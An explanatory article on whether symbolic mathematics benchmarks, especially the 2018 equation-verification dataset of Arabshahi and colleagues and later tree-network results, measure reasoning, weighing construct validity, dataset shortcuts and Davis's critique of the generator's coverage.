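# Do Mathematical Benchmarks Measure Reasoning? Equation Verification and Other Symbolic Tests of AI

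## Symbolic tasks and what it means to measure reasoning

Symbolic mathematics works with formulas rather than particular numbers. Its tasks include simplifying an expression, solving an equation, and checking whether two formulas always agree. AI researchers use such tasks to test learning systems, partly because a computer can produce any number of problems with definite answers, and partly because people seem to need reasoning to solve them. Since the mid-2010s, these systems have mostly been neural networks, programs that adjust many internal weights to fit examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

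Arabshahi, Singh and Anandkumar (2018), in *Combining Symbolic Expressions and Black-Box Function Evaluations in Neural Programs*, trained a network to label equations as true or false, and it labelled 97% of a set of new equations correctly. How well that score measures the network's ability to reason depends on what was in the set and on what one means by reasoning, and researchers disagree about both.

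### Equations, trees and computer algebra

An identity is an equation that holds for every value of its variables for which both sides are defined. For example, (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² holds for all numbers x and y, and x/x = 1 is an identity even though its left side is undefined at x = 0. Equation verification is the task of deciding whether a given equation is an identity. An equation counts as false if it fails for even one set of values for which both sides are defined, even if it holds for others. *A Flawed Dataset for Symbolic Equation Verification* (Davis, 2021), a critique of the dataset behind the 97%, includes x + y² = 1 among its examples of false equations. This equation holds when x is 1 and y is 0 but fails when both are 1.

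The network in the 2018 experiment processed each equation as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers or variables at the leaves, rather than as a line of text. In the tree for sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1, the equals sign is at the top. Its right branch ends in the number 1, and its left branch leads to a plus sign, which splits into two powers. Each power splits into the exponent 2 and a function, sine for one and cosine for the other, and each function has an x below it. The tree has a depth of 4, counting the levels below the equals sign (plus, power, sine, x).

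Researchers often measure an equation's difficulty by its depth, since a deeper equation combines more operations, but this measure is rough. The equation 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 has depth 4 if the ones are added one at a time, yet a child can check it. Arabshahi and colleagues acknowledge this, contrasting that sum with the harder case tan²θ + 1 = cos²θ. The trigonometric equation they print is not an identity. Its two sides agree at θ = 0, but at θ = π/4 the left side is 2 and the right side is ½. The correct right-hand side is sec²θ.

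Software handled formulas like these long before neural networks did. A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica, Maple or SymPy, manipulates formulas by programmed rules. One rule might replace sin²(u) + cos²(u) by 1 for any expression u, and another might collect like terms, so that 2x + 3x becomes 5x. To test an equation, the system can subtract one side from the other and check whether the result simplifies to 0. SymPy returns "true" or "false" for some equations but returns others unchanged, because its rules do not determine whether they are true.

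### When a score counts as evidence

Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating AI systems is for this reason a problem of social science measurement, like measuring ideology or democracy. They include mathematical reasoning skill among the things evaluators want to know about. A test score is a proxy for that skill. They also separate disputes about what a concept means from disputes about whether a test captures that meaning. Two people may accept the 97% as a correct count and still disagree about what it shows, because one takes reasoning to mean reaching right answers and the other takes it to mean deriving them.

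Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers faced the same difficulty in measuring personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with scoring rules. Four kinds of evidence for construct validity matter for mathematical tests.

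Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. A school algebra test with no negative numbers lacks it, however good the individual problems are. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual failing as covering only an easily measurable subset. Predictive validity is the extent to which scores predict performance elsewhere, usually later. If systems that verify identities well are no better than others at finding new proofs, the test has little predictive validity, at least for that purpose. Convergent validity requires that tests of the same ability agree, so a system good at verifying identities should also be good at simplifying formulas. Discriminant validity requires that scores on tests of different abilities not correlate strongly. If scores on identities rise and fall exactly with scores on the birth dates of famous mathematicians,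 both tests may be measuring memory.

Current reasoning benchmarks have trouble with discriminant validity, the requirement that tests of different abilities give distinguishable results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight whose scores were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. The paper then fitted two statistical models to the answers to individual questions in each pair of benchmarks. One gave each language model a single ability across the pair, and the other gave it a separate ability on each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the prediction of held-out answers by 0.011 when the pair consisted of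 a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore improved prediction no more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same, because a general ability that lifts every score would produce a similar pattern, and the paper did not correct for one.

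A system may also score well without the intended skill by using a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the answer because of how the dataset was made. For example, if the program that generates the false equations tends to make them long, a network that had learned only to count symbols would do well without having learned any trigonometry. Davis argues that the dataset behind the 97% is open to shortcuts and also contains too narrow a range of true equations.

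Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, is another way a system can get an undeserved score. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly to include heavy exposure to the same type of problem. They imagine one system that has seen three school word problems and another that has seen 10,000. The next problem may require the first system to reason, while the second can complete a familiar pattern, even though neither has seen that exact problem before.

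One precaution is to test out of distribution, that is, on problems produced differently from the training problems or outside their range, such as equations of depth 4 after training on depths 1 to 3. The more common practice is to shuffle a single collection and hold part of it back for testing, which is how the 97% was measured. This guards against simple memorisation of the training equations but not against shortcuts, because a pattern that runs through the whole collection will also be in the held-back part.

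### Three claims that a score may be asked to support

People cite a figure like 97% to support quite different claims. One is that a particular way of building or training a network works better than another. Another is that the system can do mathematics, or some named part of it. The most ambitious is that the system can reason, with mathematics as only a sample of that ability.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer a way of seeing what each of these costs. They write an inference from a benchmark as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yield the conclusion I, and the bolder the conclusion, the longer the list of assumptions. The measurement itself is an average. For a model f and n test items, the empirical error is

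R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ the penalty for a mistake. In equation verification the penalty is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, so an accuracy of 97% is an empirical error of 0.03. To conclude that the network would do as well on fresh equations from the same source, one has to assume that the test equations are independent of the network, that they are independent draws from that source, and that there are enough of them. Numbers are the least of the worries here. With about 3,500 test equations, chance would move the figure by roughly half a percentage point either way.

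This supports a claim about methods, but only on one source of equations. To show that a method is better more generally, the ranking must hold on other sets, and rankings can be surprisingly durable. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the case of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. A benchmark can therefore rank systems reliably even if its scores are a poor guide to how well they perform. For the same reason, flaws in a set of equations may weaken a claim about methods less than they weaken the other two claims.

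A claim about mathematics further assumes that the problem set captures the essentials of the activity, that its items represent the range of that activity, and that the scoring rule reflects success at it. The first assumption is doubtful for equation verification, because mathematicians also have to find statements worth checking and prove them. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* applies the same caution to a much harder test, the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is a contest for school students. Accurate solutions to Olympiad problems do not by themselves establish expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also calls for common sense and adaptability. The objection is to the inference, since a system could have both qualities without its Olympiad score showing it.

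A claim about reasoning depends on all of this and also assumes that success at mathematics comes from an ability the system would bring to other subjects. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, complain that grand claims of general reasoning rest on narrow benchmarks such as exam questions. Results from a sound benchmark can be overextended too. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity where readers extend the result to "logical reasoning".

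The claim also needs a definition of reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a search that connects a starting point to a conclusion through intermediate steps, where both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. They distinguish it from memorisation, which is near-exact recall, and from what they call comprehension, which is answering from learned associations. A system could correctly label sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1 in any of these ways, so they consider accuracy on final answers a weak proxy for reasoning and want evaluators to examine the steps. The definition is debatable, since it would exclude a mathematician who sees at a glance that two formulas agree, but it does show that a true-or-false label is little evidence of how a system reached it.

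### Early work on equivalent expressions

The first networks in this line of work had a practical purpose. *Learning to Discover Efficient Mathematical Identities* (Zaremba, Kurach and Fergus, 2014) used them to find ways of computing the same quantity with less computation. Suppose A and B are square tables of numbers, each with a thousand rows and columns, and one needs the sum of all the entries of their matrix product AB. Multiplying first and adding afterwards takes about a billion multiplications. Adding up each column of A and each row of B, multiplying the matching totals, and adding the results gives the same number in about two million operations. The paper's program searched for such replacements by building expression trees from a small set of matrix operations. The number of possible trees grows quickly, from 39 for expressions that use the matrix twice to 9,785 for those that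 use it six times, even without the operation that requires the most computation. The program therefore learned from its solutions to simpler problems which operations to try next.

The program recognised a match by evaluating each expression on many random inputs, typically 1,000, and comparing the results, because checking the algebra symbolically was too slow. Zaremba and colleagues used the same procedure to build a training set for a neural network that sorted expression trees into classes of equivalent expressions. On the largest set, with 24,210 expressions in 1,687 classes, the network classified 95.3% of the held-out expressions correctly. Every class in the test had also appeared in training, so the network only had to recognise new members of known classes.

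The search separately tested what the network had learned, with mixed results. Learned strategies generally did much better than random search as the expressions grew, but a simple count of tree fragments from earlier solutions mostly guided the search better than the network did. In the hardest family of problems, no strategy got past the fifth level, although the network reached it in about 100 seconds on average, against 438 for random search. A high score at sorting expressions was therefore an uncertain predictor of how useful the network would be for finding identities.

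In *Learning Continuous Semantic Representations of Symbolic Expressions*, Allamanis, Chanthirasegaran and colleagues (2017; first released in 2016) made equivalence a goal in its own right. Their network turned each expression into a vector, or list of numbers, and had to give equivalent expressions the same or nearly the same vector. For instance, a + c·(a + c) and (a + c)·c + a should have matching vectors, while b + c·(a + c), which differs from the first by only one letter, should have a different one. A rival network that read expressions symbol by symbol placed the two that differ by one letter side by side, but the new network did not.

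The tests were also stricter than in 2014. The researchers kept a fifth of the equivalence classes out of training, then counted how many of the five nearest neighbours of each expression in those classes were equivalent to it. On polynomials in three variables, their method scored 86.2%, against 14.8% for the best of the other methods, though on one much smaller set an older design scored higher, 59.1% to 55.3%. In an out-of-distribution test, they trained on small expressions and tested on larger ones, and found performance only slightly worse.

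Equivalence is an attractive problem because, as these examples show, a tiny change in how an expression is written can alter its meaning, while a complete rewriting can preserve it. A network that goes by appearance should therefore fail. The problem is also hard in general. For logical formulas it includes deciding whether a formula can ever be true, and nobody knows a method for this that is fast in all cases. Allamanis and colleagues did not expect a network to overcome that difficulty, and aimed instead at expressions resembling those in the training set. For the expressions they used, a program could determine equivalence by rewriting each one in a standard form, which is how they obtained their labels. Zaremba and colleagues had obtained theirs from random evaluation, so in both studies an ordinary program had supplied every correct answer before the network's training began.

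## The case for equation verification as a testbed

Researchers who favour equation verification see it as an advantage that an ordinary program can supply every correct answer. They want a testbed, a task and dataset for trying out and comparing AI methods, and a testbed need not be a problem that anyone needs solved. In 2014 an anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, rated a paper, apparently the one by Zaremba and colleagues, high for originality and low for significance, and a defender of testbeds could accept both ratings.

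Equation verification is appealing partly because its labels are exact. An equation either is an identity or is not, whereas people may disagree about whether a film review is favourable. Examples are also easy to generate, because a program can keep making new equations out of old ones. Arabshahi and colleagues contrast equations with two other ways of teaching a network how functions behave. Lists of inputs and outputs, such as sin(−2.5) = −0.6, are just as easy to make but contain little information about how functions relate to one another. Records of every step that a program takes contain more, but they are hard to collect, and their value depends heavily on how efficient the program was. An equation such as sin²(θ) + cos²(θ) = 1 relates two functions for every θ in a single line.

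Researchers can also roughly set the difficulty by choosing how deep the equations are. This is most useful for studying compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts seen in training. For example, someone who knows that sin²(u) + cos²(u) = 1 can apply it when u is x + 3y without being taught that case. Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can do the same. *Recognizing and Verifying Mathematical Equations Using Multiplicative Differential Neural Units* (Mali, Ororbia and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1988 critique by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn for the view that they cannot, and blames the failures on the design of existing networks.

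Arabshahi, Singh and Anandkumar returned to the subject, with others, in *Tree Stack Memory Units* (2019, revised 2020). They call mathematical reasoning an "excellent test bed" for compositional generalisation, arguing that composition is easier to define there than in language or vision. For example, the meaning of "kick the bucket" does not come from kicking and buckets, and there is no agreed list of the parts that make up a photograph. In a formula, the parts and the way they combine are explicit, so an experimenter can say exactly which combinations were missing from a network's training data.

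### Building the 2018 dataset

Arabshahi and colleagues presented their dataset in 2018 at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The dataset starts from a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a well-formed formula. An equation consists of two expressions with = or ≠ between them. An expression is a constant, a variable, a function applied to one expression, or a function that joins two. Of the grammar's 28 functions, addition, multiplication and powers join two expressions. The other 25 take one: the six trigonometric functions, their inverses, the hyperbolic versions of both, and the exponential function. Subtraction and division need no symbols of their own, since x − y is x + (−1 × y) and x/y is x × y⁻¹.

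Earlier studies used at most eight functions and trees of up to 13 nodes, compared with 31 here. Arabshahi and colleagues write that the grammar covers all trigonometric and elementary algebraic identities. Davis's later critique concerns what the generator actually produced rather than what the grammar allows.

The generator started from about 140 true equations, which the researchers gathered partly from Wikipedia's list of trigonometric identities and partly by writing out basic algebra by hand. They call these axioms, though some are theorems in an ordinary textbook. They range from x = x to equations of depth 7, and include x + y = y + x and the triple-angle formula sin(3θ) = −4sin³(θ) + 3sin(θ).

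To make a new equation, the program picks a known one at random, picks a point in its tree, and applies one of four random edits. The examples below all start from x + y = y + x.

| Edit | What the program does at the chosen point | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink node | Replaces an operation with one of its own inputs | x = y + x |
| Replace node | Swaps a symbol for another of the same kind | x × y = y + x |
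| Grow node | Feeds the chosen part into another function | sin(x) + y = y + x |
| Grow sides | Adds a number to both sides, multiplies both by it, or raises both to that power | 3 × (x + y) = 3 × (y + x) |

Only the last of these results is an identity. An edit may or may not keep an equation true, so the program uses SymPy to separate the correct equations from the incorrect ones. A random change to a true equation usually makes it false, so this procedure yields far more false equations than true ones, and a network could do well by answering "false" every time.

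The researchers therefore added a second procedure that makes only true equations. It uses a dictionary, called mathDictionary, of paired patterns that are equal, such as x + y and y + x. The program picks a true equation and a point in its tree, looks for dictionary patterns that match the part below that point, and substitutes the equal pattern. For example, sin²(θ) + cos²(θ) = 1 becomes cos²(θ) + sin²(θ) = 1. The result joins the list of true equations and can itself be used for another substitution. The finished set includes true equations such as x¹ = x + 0 and (arctan 10)^(2²) = (arctan 10)^(3+1), and false ones such as π × csc(x) = −csc(x).

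The program generates equations in order of depth, and raises the depth limit only when repeated attempts at the current depth have produced nothing new. The final set has 17,632 equations, of which 8,902 are true. The paper's counts by depth are 39 equations at depth 1, 2,547 at depth 2, 12,217 at depth 3 and 2,836 at depth 4, which add up to seven more than the stated total. The generator had run out of new equations at depths 1 and 2. The supply of data is therefore unlimited only because depth can always increase, and getting many more simple equations requires adding functions, constants or starting identities.

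Anyone can inspect or extend the procedure, because Arabshahi put the generator and the training code online in the repository *Combining Symbolic and Function Evaluation Expressions In Neural Programs* (ForoughA). Critics can therefore see how the generator produces each kind of item, whereas with a collection of photographs or exam questions they can usually examine only the finished items.

### How a tree-shaped network processes an equation

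Before 2018, many networks for sequences used long short-term memory, or LSTM. A plain LSTM processes an equation one symbol at a time, updating a running memory, and has to infer from the order of the symbols which of them belong together. A tree-shaped network has this grouping built in, because its layout copies each equation's expression tree.

For sin²(θ) + cos²(θ) = 1, the computation begins at the leaves, where a small network turns each symbol (θ, 2 and 1) into a vector. Each function has its own block with its own adjustable weights. The sine block takes the vector for θ and produces a vector for sin(θ). The power block combines that with the vector for 2 to produce a vector for sin²(θ). The same happens for cos²(θ), and the addition block merges the two results into a single vector, l, for the whole left side. The right side is a single leaf, with vector r.

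The last step compares the two. The network multiplies the matching entries of l and r, adds up the products to get the dot product l · r, and converts this into a probability that the equation is true:

p = σ(l · r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A positive dot product gives a probability above one half, and a negative one gives a probability below it. Training adjusts the weights in all the blocks until true equations in the training set get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0.

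This formula builds in some knowledge of equality. Swapping the two sides leaves l · r unchanged, so the network always gives a = b and b = a the same label. In an equation like x = x, both sides have the same vector. The dot product of a vector with itself cannot be negative, so the network never rates "false" as more likely than "true" for such an equation. It has to learn everything else from examples, including that x + y equals y + x.

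These networks use the same block for every appearance of a function, so the sine block trained on shallow equations is also used in deep ones, and a network can stack any number of blocks. If each block has learned what its function does, deeper equations should pose no new kind of problem. This gives us reason to expect such networks to generalise compositionally, and testing them on unfamiliar depths can show whether they do.

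In the simplest tree networks, information from the leaves tends to fade or blow up as it passes through many blocks, and so does the training signal on its way back down. The 2018 paper's best design, the Tree-LSTM, gives each block a memory cell to counter this. For a function with two inputs, the new memory is

c = i ⊙ u + f₁ ⊙ c₁ + f₂ ⊙ c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the memories from the two branches below, u is new information, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries of i, f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them afresh at each point in the tree. Where an entry of f₁ is close to 1, the matching part of the first branch's memory passes upwards almost intact.

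The researchers also trained some of the networks on 2,000 numerical facts, such as sin(−2.5) = −0.6, and on trees that spell out decimal numbers, so that 2.5 appears as 2 × 10⁰ + 5 × 10⁻¹. They hoped that examples of what functions do to numbers would also help the networks with purely symbolic equations.

### What the networks scored

For the main experiment, the researchers shuffled all the equations, trained on 80% and tested on the rest. In a second experiment, they trained on depths 1 to 3 and tested on depth 4. They tuned every network over the same range of settings and reported the best accuracy each achieved.

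| Method | All depths, random split | Depth 4 after training on depths 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner label | 50.24% | 55.22% |
| Simple recurrent network | 66.37% | 65.15% |
| Plain LSTM | 81.71% | 76.40% |
| SymPy, with "undecided" counted as wrong | 81.74% | not reported |
| Simple tree network | 92.06% | 88.36% |
| Tree-LSTM | 95.18% | 93.27% |
| Tree-LSTM with numerical examples | 97.20% | 96.17% |

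On the 3,527 symbolic equations in the first test, the best network made about 99 mistakes and the plain LSTM about 645. Most of that gap comes from the tree layout, since even the simple tree network, with no memory cells and no numerical examples, scored ten points above the LSTM. Adding numerical examples raised the Tree-LSTM's score by two points, so knowing some values of the functions helped with formulas that contain none.

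The second experiment is better evidence of compositional generalisation. The plain LSTM labelled 83.86% of the depth-4 test equations correctly when its training set included equations of that depth, and 76.40% when it did not. The best tree network scored 96.00% with depth-4 training equations and 96.17% without them. (The precision and recall printed beside the 96.17% figure imply about 95.4%, but the difference is too small to affect the ranking.) However, depth 4 is only one level beyond the training range, and the generator makes deeper equations largely by editing shallower ones. Arabshahi and colleagues also held out depth 2 and trained on the rest, and the best network scored 97.37%.

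The best network's 15-point lead over SymPy is harder to interpret as evidence of greater skill at trigonometry, because the researchers counted every equation that SymPy left undecided as a mistake. They had also used SymPy to confirm the true equations when they built the dataset, so all of its roughly 644 mistakes were on false ones. Given the paper's description of how the equations were labeled, a one-line rule that treated "undecided" as "false" would have raised SymPy's score to 100%.

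The comparison shows that the network gives a usable verdict on many false equations for which SymPy gives none. This difference grows with depth, and SymPy's score fell to 69.44% at depth 4. The comparison cannot show that the network recognises identities that SymPy cannot confirm. An identity that SymPy failed to confirm could not enter the dataset as a true equation, so recognising it would not have raised a network's score. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say it would be interesting to see how SymPy did if something else had certified the true equations.

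Arabshahi and colleagues also used the trained networks to fill in blanks in equations. The program removed part of an equation, tried every small expression that the grammar allows in its place, and ranked the results by the network's confidence. Their conference poster shows two examples. For 4^tanh(0) = □ˣ, where the blank must equal 1, the network's top suggestions included 7⁰ and 8⁰, which are odd but correct. For tan(□) = 0.29, its top five were the numbers from 0.25 to 0.29, all with a confidence of 0.9977, although only 0.28 gives 0.29 after rounding. Exact labels make it easy to see that the network found roughly the right range but could not distinguish the right number from its neighbours.

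These are historical results on small, specialised networks. Their internal vectors had at most 50 entries, and they were trained only on the equations and numerical facts described above. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a current general-purpose model would do on the same equations.

### Four tests of composition

A single score for unfamiliar depths does not show which aspect of composition a network has trouble with, so *Tree Stack Memory Units* ran four separate tests. It also introduced the Tree-SMU, a network designed to address a weakness of tree networks, in which a small error near the leaves can grow as it passes up through a deep tree. Each Tree-SMU node has a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, so the node can use earlier results from below as well as the latest ones.

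The first test concerns localism, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts. If a network handles deep equations by working out their parts, it should also handle shallow ones. Trained on deep equations and tested on shallow ones, the new network scored 98.86%.

Productivity is the ability to build an unlimited number of expressions from a limited stock of symbols. In the productivity test, the training equations had depths of 1 to 7 and the test equations had depths of 8 to 19. The Tree-SMU scored 79.57%, the older Tree-LSTM 77.58%, and a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, 61.05%. This test was much harder than the 2018 one, which went only one level deeper than the training equations, and all three networks had plenty of room to improve.

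Under substitutivity, replacing part of an equation with something equal to it should not change the network's verdict. A network that accepts sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1 should still accept it when x + 0 replaces x. The paper presents this result only in plots, without an overall score, so it is hard to compare with the others. The fourth test, systematicity, measures whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar parts and rules. The Tree-SMU scored 83.29%, compared with 83.06% for the competing network.

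The evidence for the new design is uneven. Its two-point lead in productivity fits the idea that the stack helps with deep trees, but its 0.23-point lead in systematicity is too small to count as evidence. The results make a better case for the testbed. The network nearly solved the problem of generalizing from deep equations to shallow ones, but not the reverse, and a single overall percentage would have hidden that difference.

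### Multiplying instead of adding

Mali and colleagues took the next step in 2021. They argued that adding memory to a tree network was not enough, and that the blocks themselves needed to be more powerful. An ordinary recurrent block computes its new state from its old state z and its input x roughly as f(W₁z + W₂x). The two contributions are added together, and each has its own table of weights. A second-order block multiplies them instead:

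z_new[k] = f(Σ W[k, i, j] · z[i] · x[j] + b[k]),

where the sum runs over every pair of an entry i of the state and an entry j of the input. The effect of an input now depends on the state in which it arrives. This suits formulas, in which the same symbol can play different parts, and it lets the block imitate a machine that looks up its next state in a table.

This design needs a very large number of weights. If vectors have 50 entries and each function joins two branches, the full table has 50 × 50 × 100 = 250,000 weights for a single block. The researchers therefore also built approximations with fewer weights, and gave some of them stacks.

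They generated 41,894 new equations by the earlier method, starting from the same 140 identities. They trained on depths 1 to 7 and tested on depths 8 to 13. One of the true equations of depth 8 is

y × (1¹ × (3 + (−1 × 4^(0×1))) + x¹) = y × 2⁰ × (2 + x).

A reader can simplify it in a minute, since 4⁰ is 1 and 3 − 1 is 2, but has to keep track of many nested steps.

The best of the new networks scored 89.04%, against 87.51% for the Tree-SMU. The gain of 1.53 points is small but probably not due to chance. The researchers trained each network ten times from different random starting points, and the scores of these two typically varied by about half a point. Replacing the multiplicative connections with ordinary ones lowered the best score to 86.88%. However, about 71% of the equations at depths 8 to 13 had a depth of 8 or 9, and only 189 had a depth of 13, so the average depends mostly on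 the shallower equations.

They also reported scores of 73.09% for a plain LSTM, 81.82% for the simplest tree network and 86.8% for the Tree-LSTM. Moving from a sequence to a tree, and then adding memory cells, therefore accounts for nearly 14 of the 16 points between the plain LSTM and the best new network. Later work on trees includes *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a network that learns a sequence of operations for turning one tree into another, so its answer is a structure instead of a label.

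### Comparing designs or measuring reasoning

The modest case for equation verification is that it can be used to compare network designs, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Tree networks beat sequence networks in 2018 and again in 2021, on different sets of equations and over different depths. The scores are much less stable than the ranking. The Tree-SMU scored 79.57% at depths 8 to 19 in one paper and 87.51% at depths 8 to 13 in the other, so its scores are hard to interpret without the depths.

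Even the ranking supports only limited conclusions. A tree network receives the correct grouping of the symbols as part of its input, while a plain LSTM has to infer it. The tree network's advantage shows that this information is valuable and that the network can use it. The result should carry over to other problems where the tree can be supplied, such as computer code. Its implications are less clear for problems where the main difficulty is finding the structure. All three sets of equations also come from the same generator or a closely related one, so a quirk in how it makes false equations could favour the same design every time.

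The more ambitious reading is that a high score measures mathematical reasoning. Mali and colleagues suggest this reading when they introduce verification and completion as tasks that test such reasoning. Arabshahi and colleagues argue that a network that succeeds on equations deeper than any in its training set must have learned the properties of each function and be able to use them in more complex equations. Memorising the training equations would not be enough, because none of the deeper ones is among them. A student who could reliably tell true trigonometric equations from false ones, including unfamiliar and complicated ones, would persuade most teachers that they understood something about trigonometry.

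The argument depends on models having no easier way to get the labels right, such as a shortcut left by the generator. Success on deeper equations does not rule out such a shortcut, because the same process generates both the deep and shallow equations. Arabshahi and colleagues may have replied to Davis's critique, but no reply has turned up.

In 2018 they were fairly restrained about their testbed. They called trigonometry and algebra a case study, and planned to extend the work to inequalities, systems of equations and other areas of mathematics. They also wanted to know whether what a network learns in one area would transfer to another. Evidence of such transfer would support the ambitious reading more than another point of accuracy on the same kind of equation.

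## The case against: narrow coverage and giveaway patterns

In May 2021 Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised two objections to the way Arabshahi, Singh and Anandkumar generated their equations. One is that the generator can produce only a narrow class of true equations. The other is that it makes true and false equations so differently that a network may be able to tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

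### Two meanings of coverage

Arabshahi and colleagues claim "good coverage" of trigonometry and elementary algebra. They are comparing their dataset with earlier ones, which had fewer functions and smaller trees. Davis calls the coverage of true equations "woefully inadequate", judging it by how many of the true equations expressible in this language the generator can produce. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a dataset can use all 28 functions and still miss most of the simple facts about them. For a claim about mathematical skill, Davis's sense matters more, because misjudging an identity doesn't lower a network's score if that identity is never tested.

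The equations the generator can produce depend first on its axioms, the true equations it starts from. Of the 66 algebraic axioms Davis prints, 39 contain no variable (0 × 3 = 0, for example), and 14 of the other 27 only reorder or regroup sums and products. The list omits the general distributive law, x(y + z) = xy + xz. It includes only the cases for multiplication by 1 and by 2, such as 2(x + y) = 2x + 2y, and no other algebraic axiom lets the program multiply out a bracket by a variable. The general law has a depth of only 3, well within the range of the 2018 dataset, yet a network could score 97% on that dataset without having learned the law.

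Davis also notes the absence of two laws of exponents, xʸ · xᶻ = xʸ⁺ᶻ and (xʸ)ᶻ = xʸᶻ. The second would need to be restricted to positive x before being added, because with x = −1, y = 2 and z = ½, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1.

### Putting Davis's examples to the generator

Davis's other complaint about coverage concerns substitution. A student who knows that sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1 can get

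sin²(sin x) + cos²(sin x) = 1

by writing sin x for x in both places. The generator changes one place at a time. Changing only the first x gives sin²(sin x) + cos²(x) = 1, which is false, since at x = π/2 the left side is about 0.71. The procedure that makes only true equations cannot pass through a false one, so it cannot take this route.

The random edits could change the second x later, if the program keeps editing equations that have become false. But the tree has 12 nodes by then, and the program would have to pick the right node, the right edit and the right one of 28 functions. If the options for each choice are equally likely, that happens about once in a thousand tries. The dictionary of equal patterns would help only if the program could choose sin x for θ when replacing 1 with sin²(θ) + cos²(θ), and Arabshahi and colleagues describe no such choice.

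This identity has depth 5, so the 2018 dataset, which stops at depth 4, would have excluded it anyway. But the depth limit does not answer the objection, because sin(−sin x) = −sin(sin x) has depth 4 and needs the same double substitution, and later researchers used the same method to make much deeper equations.

Davis's second example, 2 + π = π + 2, is weaker because the generator has a way to reach it. Davis argues that the procedure for true equations has no path to it and that random edits would find it only by luck. But one of those edits, which the paper calls GrowSides, adds the same number to both sides, which always keeps a true equation true. The axioms include 2 = 2. Adding π to both sides gives 2 + π = 2 + π, and the dictionary entry for x + y then changes the right side to π + 2. If the program does not draw π as a number, it can start from π = π, which is also an axiom, and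 add 2. Davis could see no purpose in the 11 axioms that equate something with itself, but they can serve as starting points for this edit. The equation is probably in the dataset, because it has depth 2 and the generator ran at that depth until it stopped finding new equations.

The random edits can also produce 0 × sin(sin x) = 0, which Davis says is beyond their reach. The program can start with the axiom 0 × x = 0 and replace x with sin x twice, and the equation stays true each time.

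But GrowSides works only at the top of the tree and cannot replace an x further down with sin x. Davis's objection therefore still applies to identities that need a new expression in several places at once, and to those that depend on a missing law.

Even so, Davis's account of substitution is a little too strict. Arabshahi, Lu and colleagues (2019) reused the 2018 code in *Compositional Generalization with Tree Stack Memory Units*, and one of their sample equations comes from the formula tan θ = √(1 − cos²θ)/cos θ. The equation has y + x in place of θ all three times, apart from a stray exponent of 1. The program apparently matched θ to the whole of y + x and applied the formula with that substitution. It can apply a formula to a compound expression that is already in an equation, but it has few ways of introducing one.

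### Axioms that do not match the paper

Davis compared the published axioms with the paper and found that the axioms use subtraction and division, which the paper's grammar does not include. This difference matters for a pattern-matching program because x − y and x + (−1 × y) are different trees, so a rule for one does not fit the other.

Apart from one nonsensical entry, none of the axioms involve the hyperbolic functions or the exponential function. These functions can still appear in a true equation if their value makes no difference, as in 0 × cosh(x) = 0, or if SymPy can compute it. But the generator has no rule for deriving cosh²(x) − sinh²(x) = 1. The true equations therefore express properties of fewer functions than the 28 the paper counts.

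The nonsensical entry is the first trigonometric axiom, a long, false equation containing nearly every function in the language, plus a logarithm and square roots that the paper does not list. Davis could not tell why it was there. It may have been meant to register the function names with the program, though there is no evidence of that in the paper or the critique. Also, 21 trigonometric axioms mistakenly share one description, that the tangent is the ratio of sine to cosine, but this does not harm the data.

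A more damaging problem, which Davis does not mention, is visible in the sample equations that Arabshahi, Lu and colleagues print and Mali and colleagues reprint. Four of the seven have the label "correct", and two of those four are false. One of them, once simplified, reads

½ + ½√(1 − sin²(2(π − x))) + cos²(x) = 1.

At x = 0 the left side is ½ + ½ + 1 = 2. The error probably comes from a rule that replaces a cosine with a square root of fixed sign, although the correct sign depends on x. The other mislabelled equation appears to contain the same mistake with a sine. The procedure for generating true equations does not check its rules, so one bad rule can produce many wrong labels. Seven hand-picked samples cannot show how common these errors are, but a network that verified such an equation correctly would be marked wrong.

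### Cues left by the construction

Davis's second objection is that shortcuts can reveal which equations are false. A random edit can wrap any function around any other, and the result is usually false. The procedure for generating true equations seldom produces such combinations. So an equation that contains sin(sin x), or a sine raised to a power such as y + 2, is probably false, especially if the term appears only once.

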